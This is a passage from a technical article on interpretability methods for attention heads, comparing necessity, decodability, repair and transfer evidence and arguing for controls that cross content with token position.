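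Between one and nine of each model's 128 to 1,152 heads survived. A classifier trained on their outputs recognised retrieval prompts with at least 99.5% accuracy. But the record format always puts the website first and the IP address second, so a head that fetches the second field would look like one that fetches IP addresses. Swapping the two fields in half of the records would distinguish the two, and the prompts would read just as naturally.

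### Four kinds of evidence

A head that passed all these tests would matter for one task more than for others, wherever the content stood. What it contributes to that task would still be unclear. An experiment from 2026 separated four kinds of evidence that researchers often treat as one:

- **Necessity**: removing the component damages the task.
- **Decodability**: a probe can read information about the task from the component's output.
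- **Repair**: after ablation, putting the original output back into the same prompt undoes the damage.
- **Transfer**: copying the output into a prompt that asks for something else moves the answer towards what the source prompt asked for, and does so more than matched controls do.

Huang similarly ranks claims from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability, an intervention effect, a specific causal contribution and a mechanistic role. By that standard, the evidence on the five copying heads in GPT-2 Small supports claims only up to the third level, an intervention effect.

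The 2026 experiment used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. It covered five kinds of question: arithmetic, comparing numbers, classifying a number (e.g. as odd or prime), ordering dates, and adding or subtracting hours. Factual questions served as an extra control. For each kind of question, the researchers ranked heads by how much removing them reduced performance on that kind, minus the largest reduction on any other kind. They then studied the top five heads for each kind.

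Qwen's heads for time questions gave the most striking results:

| Test | Heads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation, time questions | Top five | 1.875 nats lost |
| Ablation, worst-affected other task | Top five | 0.486 nats lost |
| Output restored at the prompt's tokens | Top one | 82% of the damage repaired |
| Output restored at the answer's tokens | Top one | 6% of the damage repaired |
| Output copied from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt | Top one | Source answer up 1.209 nats |
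| Output copied between prompts with the same operation | Top one | Source answer up 1.338 nats |

Losing 1.875 nats multiplies the right answer's probability by about 0.15, while losing 0.486 multiplies it by about 0.62. So the five heads mattered much more for time questions than for anything else tested. The repair results suggest that the top head has its effect while the model processes the question, before it starts to answer. With only this evidence, one might well have called it a head for time arithmetic.

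In the transfer test, researchers check whether the head carries the operation itself. Suppose the model has to answer "What time is it 2 hours before 5?", and they copy in the head's output from "What time is it 2 hours after 5?" If the head carries an instruction to add, the model should become more likely to answer 7, the source prompt's answer, instead of 3. In the experiment, the source answer became about 3.4 times as probable.

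A *same-computation control* tests whether the operation was responsible for the effect. Both prompts ask for the same operation but differ in wording or context, so copying the head's output introduces no new operation. Copying it still made the source answer about 3.8 times as probable. It also raised the probability of other answers, including impossible ones that had the right format. The head was therefore carrying a good deal of information from the source prompt, and the results give no evidence that its effect was specific to addition.

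That makes sense for a head in the model's first layer, which works directly on word embeddings. Its output is a mixture of the words it attends to. "After" may be one of them, but copying the output also copies the others.

A *same-answer control* instead keeps the answer and changes the operation, for example by pairing a sum and a product that both equal 9. If copying between such prompts moves the output as much as the main test did, the head could be carrying the answer or the general context. The output of another Qwen head seemed to encode comparisons such as "largest" and "smallest". Adding the relevant part of that output to a later layer raised the source answer by 0.222 nats, but it didn't change the model's choice on any of ten close questions, and same-answer controls could move the output about as much.

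Across the three models, the researchers ran transfer tests on eight heads or groups of heads whose damage they could mostly repair at the prompt's tokens, and none passed. In five cases, the likelihood of the source answer fell or barely changed. In the other three, the effect was too broad to count as a change of operation.

Some of these transfers may have failed because the head held no readable operation to transfer. The study counted Mistral's top head for dates as decodable, apparently because a probe could identify which *kind* of question the model was answering. The probe distinguished "before" from "after" only 56% of the time, with two possibilities. For the top head on comparisons, it identified which of five comparisons the prompt asked for only 4% of the time.

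Llama's heads for classifying numbers are a stronger example of information that can be decoded but not transferred. A probe on the top head identified the type of question 92% of the time, but when the researchers copied the top five heads' outputs from the second half of the source prompt, the answer changed in only 1.3% of trials.

Even the necessity results were less stable than they first appeared. Removing Qwen's top five arithmetic heads did 0.364 nats of damage on the original arithmetic questions and at most 0.051 on other tasks. In a larger test that counted changed answers, the damage was 9.2% for arithmetic and up to 10.0% for other tasks, mostly on time questions.

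The experiment does not separate content from position. Each kind of question had a fixed template and only 25 items, and the researchers put the relevant token in the same position in both prompts of a transfer pair. If "after" and "before" always occupy the same position, a head that copies whatever word is there could pass the necessity and repair tests.

### Moving the passage

Gema and colleagues combined several of these controls in their July 2026 study of retrieval heads. Ablating the top 50 heads reduced Qwen3-8B's score to zero. Ablating random heads, or heads that contributed mainly from outside the relevant passage, did little harm.

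Without the top heads, the model could still identify a city's country, answer popular trivia questions and add two numbers. But its accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on a test of combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on a test of tracking objects through a story. Neither test was used to choose the heads.

General support is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the control questions were short, so a head that helps with any long text could still have passed. A better-matched control would be a long text followed by a question that doesn't depend on it, much like the records in the study by Kadir and colleagues.

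The study also gives two reasons to doubt a simple explanation based on position. It placed the passage at ten depths in texts of ten lengths, so a head tied to one depth, or to one distance from the end, would have missed the passage in most of the 100 combinations.

The other reason is the method of ablation. Gema and colleagues replaced each head's query with an average query but left its keys, values and the rotary rotation intact. A head that attends purely by distance would keep much of its usual pattern, because the rotation still supplies the distance, so ablating it this way should do little damage. The collapse suggests that the top heads need a query that reflects the current text.

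That query could still contain a position computed from the text, such as "the tenth item", as in the list experiments of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. The ranking also pooled all depths, so a head that works only near the end of a text could have scored well overall. It used only trials with largely correct answers, so if the model does better at some depths, those depths would have more trials. Measuring the damage separately at each depth would complete the crossed design.

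### What the controls cost

Sentences like "The cat, the dog chased" are grammatical but rare. If the intact model often fails to identify their subjects, ablating a subject head may do little damage. The model might also process unusual sentences with different heads. Researchers should therefore report the intact model's score in every cell of the crossed table, and be cautious about any cell where it is low.

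A different language can make the comparison more natural. In German, "Der Hund jagte den Kater" and "Den Kater jagte der Hund" both mean that the dog chased the tomcat. The articles show who did what, and the two nouns swap places without changing the length of the sentence. If each word is one token, the dog moves from token 2 to token 5. Putting the object first is less common but still ordinary in German. For lists and records, researchers can usually rearrange the items.

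Crossing content with position also multiplies the number of runs. Five types of content at ten positions make 50 combinations, and 100 prompts for each make 5,000 prompts. Ablating each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads on all of them would take 720,000 runs before batching. Finding candidate heads on a smaller set of prompts, then crossing content with position only for those heads, would take less compute but could miss a head that matters only in unusual positions.

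Null results need controls too. Backup heads can hide the effect of an ablation, and a transfer can fail even when the vector carries the task, as the 2026 experiment's positive controls show. In Qwen, adding a vector already known to carry a task raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite task. The transfer tests on attention heads were of this harder kind, since the receiving prompt already specified an operation.

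The researchers also trained three tiny models to add and subtract. In one, they found a compact signal for the operation, and replacing it redirected the answer 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest control. The other two models formed no such strong signal. This shows that an override is possible, but the signal was in the residual stream, not in a single head's output. The full transfer test also covered only about eight of the fifteen combinations of model and question type. The researchers therefore conclude only that their tests did not find portable operations in these heads, not that the models lack them.

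Bayat Makou and colleagues dealt with the same difficulty by including small models whose two rules were known to use different components, and their tests detected the difference. For their main experiment, they also calculated the smallest advantage the test could reliably detect, which was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model. An equivalent check for position could use the tiny models that Urrutia and colleagues trained on purely positional and purely symbolic tasks, since the right label for each is already known.

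A successful transfer would not establish specialisation either, because the transferred information can be about position, as it mostly was with GPT-2 Small's S-inhibition heads.
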